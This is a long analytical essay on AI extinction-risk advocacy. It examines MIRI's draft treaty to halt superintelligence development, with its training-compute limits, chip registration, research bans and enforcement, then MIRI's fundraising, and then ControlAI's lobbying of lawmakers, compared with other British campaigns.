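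Technical research was the main work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) until about 2022. The institute took its present name in 2013 and spent several years on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017 its leaders began to worry that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added some research closer to engineering. By 2020 they doubted that their own work or anyone else's would succeed in time. The success of ChatGPT then brought extinction risk into public discussion, and in 2023 MIRI shifted much of its effort to communication. In 2024 it started a technical governance programme, whose researchers wrote the draft agreement. MIRI still does a small amount of alignment research.

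MIRI has also changed the wording of its mission. MIRI (2017) told donors that it wanted to ensure that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact on the world". MIRI (2024) described its mission as "addressing the most serious hazards" of such AI. By November 2025, MIRI said its work was intended "to help prevent human extinction from the development of artificial superintelligence". This wording no longer presupposes that somebody will build the technology. MIRI adds on the same page that the only reasonable response is "to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment. Read literally, that is stricter than the draft agreement, which would let people keep using today's models and training small new ones.

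MIRI says that its earlier efforts failed. That failure is some evidence that alignment is hard, but not much evidence that a far larger effort would also fail. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 (MIRI, 2025), a tiny fraction of the budgets of the companies building AI.

### Why a halt and not a safer race

MIRI thinks that even a well-funded crash programme would probably pick the wrong solution. Its managers would need enough expertise to recognise the few people who can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, among many with strong incentives to oversell their own. They would also have to be willing to reject every proposal if all of them were bad.

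MIRI also rejects the idea of building a superintelligence and keeping it locked away. A completely isolated system could do no harm, but it would also be useless, and companies want systems that change the world. MIRI doesn't think a country could protect itself by building superintelligence first, either. It compares superintelligence to a suicide bomb that kills everyone, including its maker. If that comparison is right, no government gains by winning the race, and each would give up much less by signing a treaty than it seems.

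Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim, which is narrower than the title, is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. The prediction could no longer apply after a real advance in understanding, which is why MIRI wants a halt that can end.

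The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, a retired three-star general and Whoopi Goldberg. Reviewers were divided, and MIRI acknowledges that some dismissed it. MIRI also reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but adds that it is not yet clear how much action will follow.

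MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. MIRI introduces the figure with the words "If we were to put a number on" it. The figure is a measure of how confident a few people are in their own argument, since an event that has never happened has no historical frequency. The argument set out earlier has five steps before its conclusion, and someone who treated those steps as independent would have to be about 98% sure of each to end up above 90%. The steps are not independent, and there may be other routes to extinction, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how much certainty the figure implies.

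The case for the draft agreement does not depend on that estimate. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance of extinction, which they consider a common view among experts. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They argue that societies take strict precautions against far smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power, so a 10% chance of human extinction should be intolerable.

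This means that people who think MIRI's leaders are much too gloomy can still support the proposal. But the agreement's downsides matter more if the risk is 10% than if it is 90%. A halt that might last decades, backed by the threat of military force, could itself cause a disaster. Scher and colleagues say that racing is the greater danger, but they don't quantify the danger of their own plan, so a reader who puts the risk at 10% can't check the comparison.

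### Two governments in charge

Any state could join the agreement. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would set policy and could act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the council would appoint for four years. In an emergency the director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

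Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the lead because neither can stop the race alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer might need only a couple of years to catch up.

Other members would have little say over the rules, because an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. France or India, for example, would have to accept rules that the United States and China could change without them. In return, members could own large clusters of AI chips under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to sell such chips to non-members. Scher and colleagues leave room for a larger council, and concede that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests.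 Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The draft agreement defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the draft creates a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. Inspectors then only have to count the computing operations used in training.

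### The limits on training

The limits refer to the total FLOP used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports it in advance with all code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

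The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher, and the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better methods will let developers do more with the same computation. They point out that the great powers have accepted limits below their existing strength before, as when they scrapped dozens of warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

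Companies could keep running the models they had already trained, including those above the limit. Many of these are open models that anyone can download, so they could not be recalled by treaty, but the separate limit on further training would stop developers from improving them much. The technical body could also let whole fields, such as self-driving cars and medicine, exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

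The technical body would also use the middle band to check whether anyone had found better methods despite the research rules described below. It would test the models trained in the band, and if they became more capable from one year to the next at the same amount of computation, it could lower the limits.

### Finding the chips

No one can enforce a limit on training without knowing where the chips are. Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that the government had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip.

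Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay in place if inspectors had access to it, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would also need to check what chips are being used for, since their location doesn't show this. With present methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would largely prevent training but still allow finished models to run. They could also install cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. If none of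 this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that governments could monitor securely from a distance would make much of this unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues think good versions are probably two to five years away.

The sixteen-chip limit makes sense only alongside the training limits, because together they determine how long it would take to break the ban with unregistered chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Scher and colleagues assume that the owner uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed, and keeps the chips busy half the time, which cancels that gain. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may hold without registering them, then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate they take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where a developer needs approval, and about two years to reach the prohibited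 level of 10^24 FLOP.

Few people would bother to run a secret project for two years to train a model weaker than DeepSeek-V3. But the limit on further training of existing models is ten times lower, so someone who downloaded a powerful open model could break it after 73 days of training on sixteen unregistered chips, which the agreement lets people keep at home.

Larger hidden clusters would be much faster, but also easier to find. Scher and colleagues set out how quickly they expect governments to find clusters of each size:

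| Cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | All such clusters found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Under the schedule, governments would still be looking for the smallest of these clusters in the second year, so a country could be in breach through no fault of its own. The schedule also leaves little margin, since a cluster of a hundred chips that started training on the first day would reach the prohibited level seventeen days after the authorities were due to find it.

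### Forbidden research

Like Aguirre's cap, these limits would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run below 10^22 FLOP could match the results of a 10^24 FLOP run today, and its developer would not have to report it.

The draft therefore restricts research as well. The restrictions cover work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading one training run across many small sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling,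 could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track their employment, and place auditors in companies that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred essential to the most advanced models. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum in other member states.

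The United States has some experience with this kind of control. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have never decided whether this rule violates free speech. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case.

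### When a state breaks the rules

A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The other state would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The council could then order an inspection of the suspected site, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could call for sanctions, require closer monitoring or make the state give up hardware.

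As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The acting member would need credible evidence that the target was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. It would have to explain its actions publicly, keep them proportionate and stop once the threat was over. It could not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

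Members could use the same measures against states that had never joined. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states take such measures, but not that the measures are lawful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Governments have long disagreed about how far that permits a first strike, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

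The procedure would work much better against a small country than against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. An inspection needs the consent of every council member, so each of them could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have access to the other's declared facilities and could rely on its own spies. But if one suspected a hidden site and the other refused to open it, the first country's main remaining option would be to threaten sabotage or attack. Between these two countries, the agreement would partly rest on deterrence, much like the strategy that the Center for AI Safety's director co-wrote in March 2025.

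A member could leave with a year's notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, wording borrowed from arms control treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

### How the halt could end

The agreement has no end date, and its articles do not specify when the halt must end. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving the problems they had set themselves, and there would have to be an established consensus that their methods worked on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might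 add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

These conditions are more specific than those in the Future of Life Institute's statement, but they include no equivalent of "strong public buy-in". In practice, the halt would end when the United States and China agreed to raise the limits, and neither government would have to consult its own citizens or those of other countries.

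Scher and colleagues use the word "premature" in the title literally. The last stage in their outline of a possible future is the safe creation of superintelligence, which they think could take decades to reach. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and ending a long halt early is easier than extending a short one. They also expect governments to need time for other problems, such as mass unemployment, even if alignment turns out to be easy.

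Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to have AI systems do the alignment research. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough might already be dangerous, and nobody would have good grounds for trusting their answers.

### Objections to the plan

Scher and colleagues raise most of the obvious objections themselves. They admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. They reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is an odd argument for MIRI to rely on, because it assumes that somebody might align a superintelligence soon, which MIRI thinks very unlikely. It may persuade readers who are more hopeful about alignment and worry about tyranny,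 but the simpler reply for readers who share MIRI's view is that surveillance is better than extinction.

Neither reply makes the surveillance less severe for the people under it. The draft would let a researcher's own government supervise interviews with foreign officials to prevent misconduct, but that would not help a researcher who mainly feared their own government. Scher and colleagues mention narrow legal powers and transparency as possible safeguards, but leave the details to each country.

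Progress in algorithms is a harder problem because the agreement's remedy for it is the hardest part to enforce. Somebody would probably notice a large project, which needs many people and chips, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore a new approach to AI without being caught. One discovery can make a large difference. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of normal progress. A similar discovery made in secret could make the limits obsolete before the technical body had any reason to lower them.

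The agreement also assumes that existing models cannot do this research themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running such models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. If that changes, inspectors will have to monitor how people use finished models as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues are not sure this would be possible. They cite this as a reason to act soon, but it is also a reason to doubt that the published version would still be enough.

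Secret projects would be easier to detect at large sites than at small ones. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. To find sites with fewer than about a thousand chips, governments would depend on sales records, informers and luck. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone would miss many chips.

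A government might also cheat openly, by expelling inspectors from a known data centre and starting to train. By the same calculation, 100,000 H100s would reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP in under four months, and other countries would have that long to respond. Scher and colleagues think a cheating government might need a decade or more if the world had destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them. They decided against requiring this destruction because it would also end the safe uses of AI, and because they are optimistic that good monitoring and political will would be enough. They mention stronger protections, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but did not include them in the draft.

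They say less about the benefits the world would lose. They list the loss of useful AI capabilities and the costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks, and reply that existing models and specialised research would survive. They do not estimate how far a halt of several decades would set back medicine or economic growth. They hope the research limits will do negligible damage outside AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the ban on improving chip manufacturing processes. As they note elsewhere, the same processes also make smartphone chips, so the ban would affect much more than AI.

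The last difficulty is getting the United States and China to agree. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to do so, and that the United States would be giving up its lead. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger. They describe a gradual route in the meantime, beginning with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on essential services such as power grids and hospitals. Later steps would include secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, followed by binding limits.

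MIRI has since compiled statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures, in a memo last updated in October 2026, to show that China wants to cooperate on AI governance. These statements are a reasonable basis for opening talks, but weak evidence that China or the United States would let the other's inspectors into its data centres. The drafters' central prediction, that leaders who understood the danger would reach an agreement, is untested. A leader who fully accepted the danger might still distrust the other side too much to sign.

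### The appeal to donors

MIRI, which wrote the draft, is a charity and has to raise money for this work. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It planned to raise $4.4 million from donors, with the first $1.6 million matched by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker that supports work on existential risks. MIRI said it chose the target because it wanted two years of reserves, expected to end 2025 with $10 million, and planned to spend about $8 million in 2026.

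MIRI opened the appeal with a mild description of itself as a nonprofit that helps humanity "make smart and sober decisions" about smarter-than-human AI, then quoted the book's prediction that everyone will die. It told donors that the race to superintelligence has to stop, that stopping it will take international coordination, and that MIRI had one team working to alert the public and another to help policymakers respond. As evidence of progress, it cited the book's sales, millions of views for interviews with the book's authors, testimony to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and a presentation on verification to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers. It promised to turn its research into "shovel-ready packages" that politicians could use.

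MIRI acknowledged that it did not know whether donors who had funded its mathematics would also fund campaigning. Donors gave $1.8 million, enough to secure the whole match, but the total of $3.4 million was 57% of the target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) estimates that about 350 people and organisations gave. More than half were new, but returning donors provided 62% of the money. About 70% of the money arrived on or after Christmas Day.

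In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the original goal, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI says all this money has roughly tripled its reserves, which would last about three years at the planned rate of spending.

The public appeal brought in only about a ninth of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from the campaign and the two gifts. MIRI has relied on large donors before. According to its *Top Contributors*, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has given the most, at $15.9 million. The cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin is next with $5.4 million, and the Future of Life Institute has given about $412,000. MIRI wants to persuade the general public and heads of government, but its budget for the next few years depends mostly on a handful of wealthy people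 who were already concerned about AI.

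## ControlAI's campaign for a ban and its case to funders

MIRI's drafters think leaders would agree to a halt if they understood the danger, and ControlAI is trying to explain it to them. Its staff ask politicians for meetings, tell them that superintelligence could kill everyone, and ask for their public support. The group began in October 2023 and ran three campaigns in quick succession, one against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. It now wants $50 million a year to do this work on a much larger scale.

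### The end and the means

ControlAI words its mission differently for different readers. Its *About Us* page gives the purpose as reducing "the risks to humanity from artificial intelligence". That wording would also cover deepfakes, so it may be left over from the group's earlier work on them. The *2025 Impact report* gives a narrower purpose, to avert the extinction risks of superintelligence. A longer extract, posted by the group's founder Andrea Miotti (Andrea, 2026), adds that this requires preventing the development of superintelligence. The version for donors is the most specific. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that ControlAI "must secure an international prohibition" to achieve its mission.

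ControlAI's goal is therefore human survival, and it considers a ban necessary to achieve it. In articles for the general public, ControlAI barely distinguishes between the two. In September 2026, Miotti told readers of the British broadcaster LBC that a worldwide prohibition is "the only way" to prevent the threat, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He repeated the demand that month in Time's *Governments must prohibit superintelligent AI while we still can* (2026).

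The definition of superintelligence also varies. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) uses a conventional definition: AI that outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Nobody could be sure that a system met this definition until it had defeated a nation. The LBC article gives a third definition: swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. This definition assumes that superintelligence can't be controlled, so a company that expected to control its system could reply that it was not building superintelligence.

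ControlAI is also unclear about how long the ban should last. *For Strategic Partners*, an older campaign page, recommended a legal prohibition "until adequate security measures and international agreements are in place". The funding plan and the LBC article give no condition for lifting the ban, though they don't call it permanent either. In the funding plan, the international agreement is itself the ban, so it could hardly be what ends it.

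### Is a ban the only way?

ControlAI argues that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to control it, so nobody should build it. It adds that only governments can make sure nobody does. Someone who accepts the first two claims has good reason to want an international ban, since a national one would leave every other country free to continue. The claim that only governments can prevent development is harder to defend.

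Miotti and colleagues make a more careful claim in a footnote to the funding plan. They acknowledge that some experts have ideas about how to build superintelligence safely, but say that none of these ideas has broad support and that most experts can agree only that a superintelligence will not kill us if we don't build it. This last point is close to a truism. Experts would also agree that nobody would die in car crashes if there were no cars, but few conclude that banning cars is the only way to make roads safe. The argument for a ban also depends on the claims that we might not recover from the first failure and that no safe method will be ready in time.

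Some people who share the fear doubt that last claim, or at least want to improve the odds. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay by six authors, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay would give society more time to solve the problems. Miotti says slowing down would not help prevent extinction, but gives no argument in the LBC article that researchers would still be unable to control superintelligence after ten more years. If they had learned to control it by then, the delay would have achieved what Miotti wants from a ban.

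Still, the two positions are compatible unless the ban is permanent, because a government could forbid superintelligence now and permit slow, supervised work on it later. Kokotajlo himself endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition that ControlAI published in Canada, which AI Governance Tracker summarises in *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

In practice, ControlAI supports several measures short of a ban. It recommends kill switches for advanced systems and restrictions on "precursors", such as systems that improve themselves or develop other AI systems. It also backs a bill that would let American regulators throttle, suspend or shut down a dangerous model, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from the Office of Rep. Lieu.

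ControlAI refuses to support measures that it thinks don't address the real problem, and its main example is a moratorium on data centres. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta want superintelligence, and that new data centres are only a means to it. ControlAI also fears that a country that gave up data centres on its own would fall behind. It prefers agreements that bind each country only if others join.

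### What the experts agree on

The headline on ControlAI's home page is "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". It refers to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, whose signatories called for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not say that the risks were equally large or call for a ban. The signatories included the heads of leading AI companies, who continued to develop AI after signing.

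Experts don't broadly agree about the danger, though a lawmaker could easily come away thinking they do. In the 2023 survey that MIRI's drafters cite, most AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. Yann LeCun and others reject a central step of the argument. "Top experts" is an accurate description of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but it doesn't indicate how many of their colleagues disagree.

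ControlAI has two replies. The first, in the footnote, is that experts agree only that not building superintelligence is safe. The second is that experts understate their fears in public. Miotti and colleagues say that many researchers at AI companies worry about extinction and arrange their lives around it, but rarely say so openly. As evidence, they cite conversations at house parties in the San Francisco Bay Area and a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A senator asked Altman whether his earlier warning about the greatest threat to humanity's existence referred to jobs. Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment.

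The Altman example is fair and supports the claim that company leaders soften their language. The house party guests are a poor sample, since people who attend a party to discuss extinction with campaigners are likely to be more worried about it than people who don't.

A government does not have to wait for a consensus before acting on a risk of extinction, but anyone who makes this argument has to admit that there is disagreement.

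### From a meeting to a treaty

Miotti and colleagues work backwards from the ban to set out ControlAI's theory of change, meaning how they expect its activities to lead to that result. Executive branch officials negotiate treaties, so enough of them in enough powerful countries must want one. They seldom take bold positions by themselves. They respond to colleagues, families, the news, legislators and voters, so ControlAI tries to reach them through all of these.

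ControlAI begins its campaign with lawmakers. Its advisers write to politicians they have never met, then explain in a meeting what superintelligence is and why it might cause extinction. Miotti and colleagues believe ignorance is the main obstacle. In their view, most politicians have never heard the warning in plain terms, and "a single honest conversation" is often enough to win them over.

ControlAI next addresses the public through advertising, journalists and online video makers. It gives people tools for writing to their representatives, so that politicians who have heard the warning from advisers also hear it from constituents.

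At the end of each briefing, ControlAI's advisers ask the politician to make a public commitment by signing a statement. Miotti and colleagues compare the process to a sales funnel, with a number to raise at every stage. ControlAI first counted signatures, then began to count speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker mentions extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence after being briefed. Miotti and colleagues say these targets are so plain that a new graduate can pursue them without special talent. They contrast this with writing a book like Yudkowsky and Soares's, which nobody can do every week.

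National laws are supposed to follow from the commitments. A coalition of countries would then agree on an international ban and enforce it with inspections and sanctions like those used against the spread of nuclear weapons. Miotti does not want a global regulator. In the LBC article, the coalition grows through agreements between pairs of countries, backed by deterrence and by the West's control over advanced chips. This design is looser than MIRI's draft, which includes an executive council, a technical body and inspectors.

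Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* adds that a moratorium is urgent because within a few years better algorithms and chips might make superintelligence projects too small for inspectors to detect.

Miotti and colleagues argue that awareness must be both widespread and specific. They expect officials to ignore a small faction that demands a ban, and governments to respond to a general dislike of AI with half-measures that don't address superintelligence. ControlAI therefore counts staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, ran adverts about childhood and manual work.

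The weakest part of the theory is the belief that the obstacle is a lack of awareness. The heads of AI companies have known about the extinction argument for years and still compete to build more capable systems. ControlAI's own results also count against this belief. About half of the British lawmakers it briefs do not go on to support the campaign, even though those who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who refuse one.

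### The record since December 2024

ControlAI has published enough figures to give a rough chronology:

| Date | Reported result |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | ControlAI begins contacting British parliamentarians |
| January 2026 | Over 200 parliamentarians briefed, over 110 British supporters, two debates in the House of Lords |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers and over 90 US congressional offices briefed |
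| May 2026 | 125 British supporters |
| August 2026 | Over 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries, over 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters |

ControlAI did this with fewer than fifteen people, and with one staff member each in Canada and Germany. The staff member in Canada, who had no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. Parliamentary hearings followed, with testimony from Miotti, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. In the United States, ControlAI's advisers had met only 18 members of Congress in person when Miotti and colleagues wrote their plan. They presumably spoke to staff in most of the other congressional offices.

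ControlAI reports that supporters have sent lawmakers over 200,000 messages, but these came from about 30,000 people, who sent roughly seven each.

The British statement matters more because its text does not mention a ban. Its signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They declare that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and call on the government to introduce the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI systems. A lawmaker could sign this and still want a licensed British company to build superintelligence. Andrea accurately describes the signatories as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat, but ControlAI's home page lists them below a call to prohibit superintelligence.

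One supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, tabled an amendment with ControlAI's help on 18 March 2026. The amendment, NC12, is a proposed new clause for a government cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. An emergency is defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored the amendment.

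NC12 would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. By ControlAI's account of the danger, a minister who waited for an emergency might no longer be able to shut the system down. The clause is useful to the campaign because the report it requires would oblige a government department to consider superintelligence as a threat. The House of Commons had not considered the clause by early May 2026.

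The Canadian statement is much closer to ControlAI's real aim. Its signatories ask Canada to negotiate a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, under a "trust but verify" regime. The phrase, which recalls Ronald Reagan's slogan for arms control with the Soviet Union, implies that countries would inspect each other. AI Governance Tracker lists several senators and Liberal, Conservative and independent MPs among the signatories. The Bloc Québécois MP Martin Champoux signed on behalf of his party's MPs. Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the statement.

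ControlAI has also written legislation. *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a text that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and have Britain begin leading negotiations for an international agreement. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it, and in September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill based on ControlAI's work. Miotti reports that, within days of an Anthropic engineer's much-publicised resignation that month, more than 70 parliamentarians publicly urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. Their appeal is much better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures.

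Miotti says ControlAI has shared a separate draft with congressional offices of both parties. The draft would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development to continue, including for defence.

### How it compares with eight other campaigns

On the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 supporters in sixteen months was a good result. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. Part of their data also comes from ControlAI.

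They compared how many people each campaign recruited, how long it took and how many staff it had, and considered the advantages each had at the start. Two of the eight did not recruit members of a parliament. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge was for local councillors, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. Dividing the figures for the others gives annual rates:

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Period | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
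|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
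| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI does well on both measures. The Big Ask recruited faster but had several times the staff, and Zero Hour may have been as efficient, depending on how many people it actually had. Most of the older campaigns also started with a familiar cause, whereas few British politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024. lgonza and the co-author set ControlAI a demanding standard by choosing well-known and fairly successful campaigns to compare it with.

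However, two of their judgements are too generous. They rate the commitment ControlAI asks for as "high", and their example of high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation. The British statement names no legislation, whereas Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill. The statement urges the government to keep a promise it has already made, which is easy for a Labour MP to support.

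They also report that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, more than the 6.8% of councillors who took the Palestine pledge. With 125 signatories, that percentage implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster. But 32 of the signatories sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The 93 at Westminster are 6.6% of that total, slightly below the percentage for councillors.

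Recruiting supporters is also poor evidence of influence on policy. The Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that takes almost no effort to sign, yet the government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. The Conservative Environment Network recruited 130 MPs but had only 49 after one election. A critic of ControlAI can fairly say that an MP's support doesn't guarantee a vote. The government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills like Sobel's very rarely become law.

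ControlAI replies that each public supporter makes it safer for the next politician to speak, and lgonza and the co-author point to the Lords debates and NC12 as signs that the funnel is reaching its later stages. The Big Ask shows that easy commitments can come before a law, but it also had around 200,000 people writing to MPs, a coalition of more than a hundred organisations and a public that already accepted climate change as a problem.

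ControlAI has had little contact with government ministers, who matter most in its own theory. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. They warn that the two counts are not directly comparable, since ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. Even so, the funding plan depends on persuading the executive branch, and the companies have far better access to it.

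The two conclude that further funding for ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options "to those who take seriously" the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The condition is essential because the comparison provides no evidence that the risk is real. It also omits the cost per supporter and doesn't compare ControlAI's work with technical research or other ways of reducing the risk. It supports only the narrower finding that ControlAI recruits politicians quickly with few staff.

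### What $50 million a year would buy

Miotti and colleagues call $50 million a rough estimate and say that the right figure could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million a year. They describe what they would do with it, and with ten times as much:

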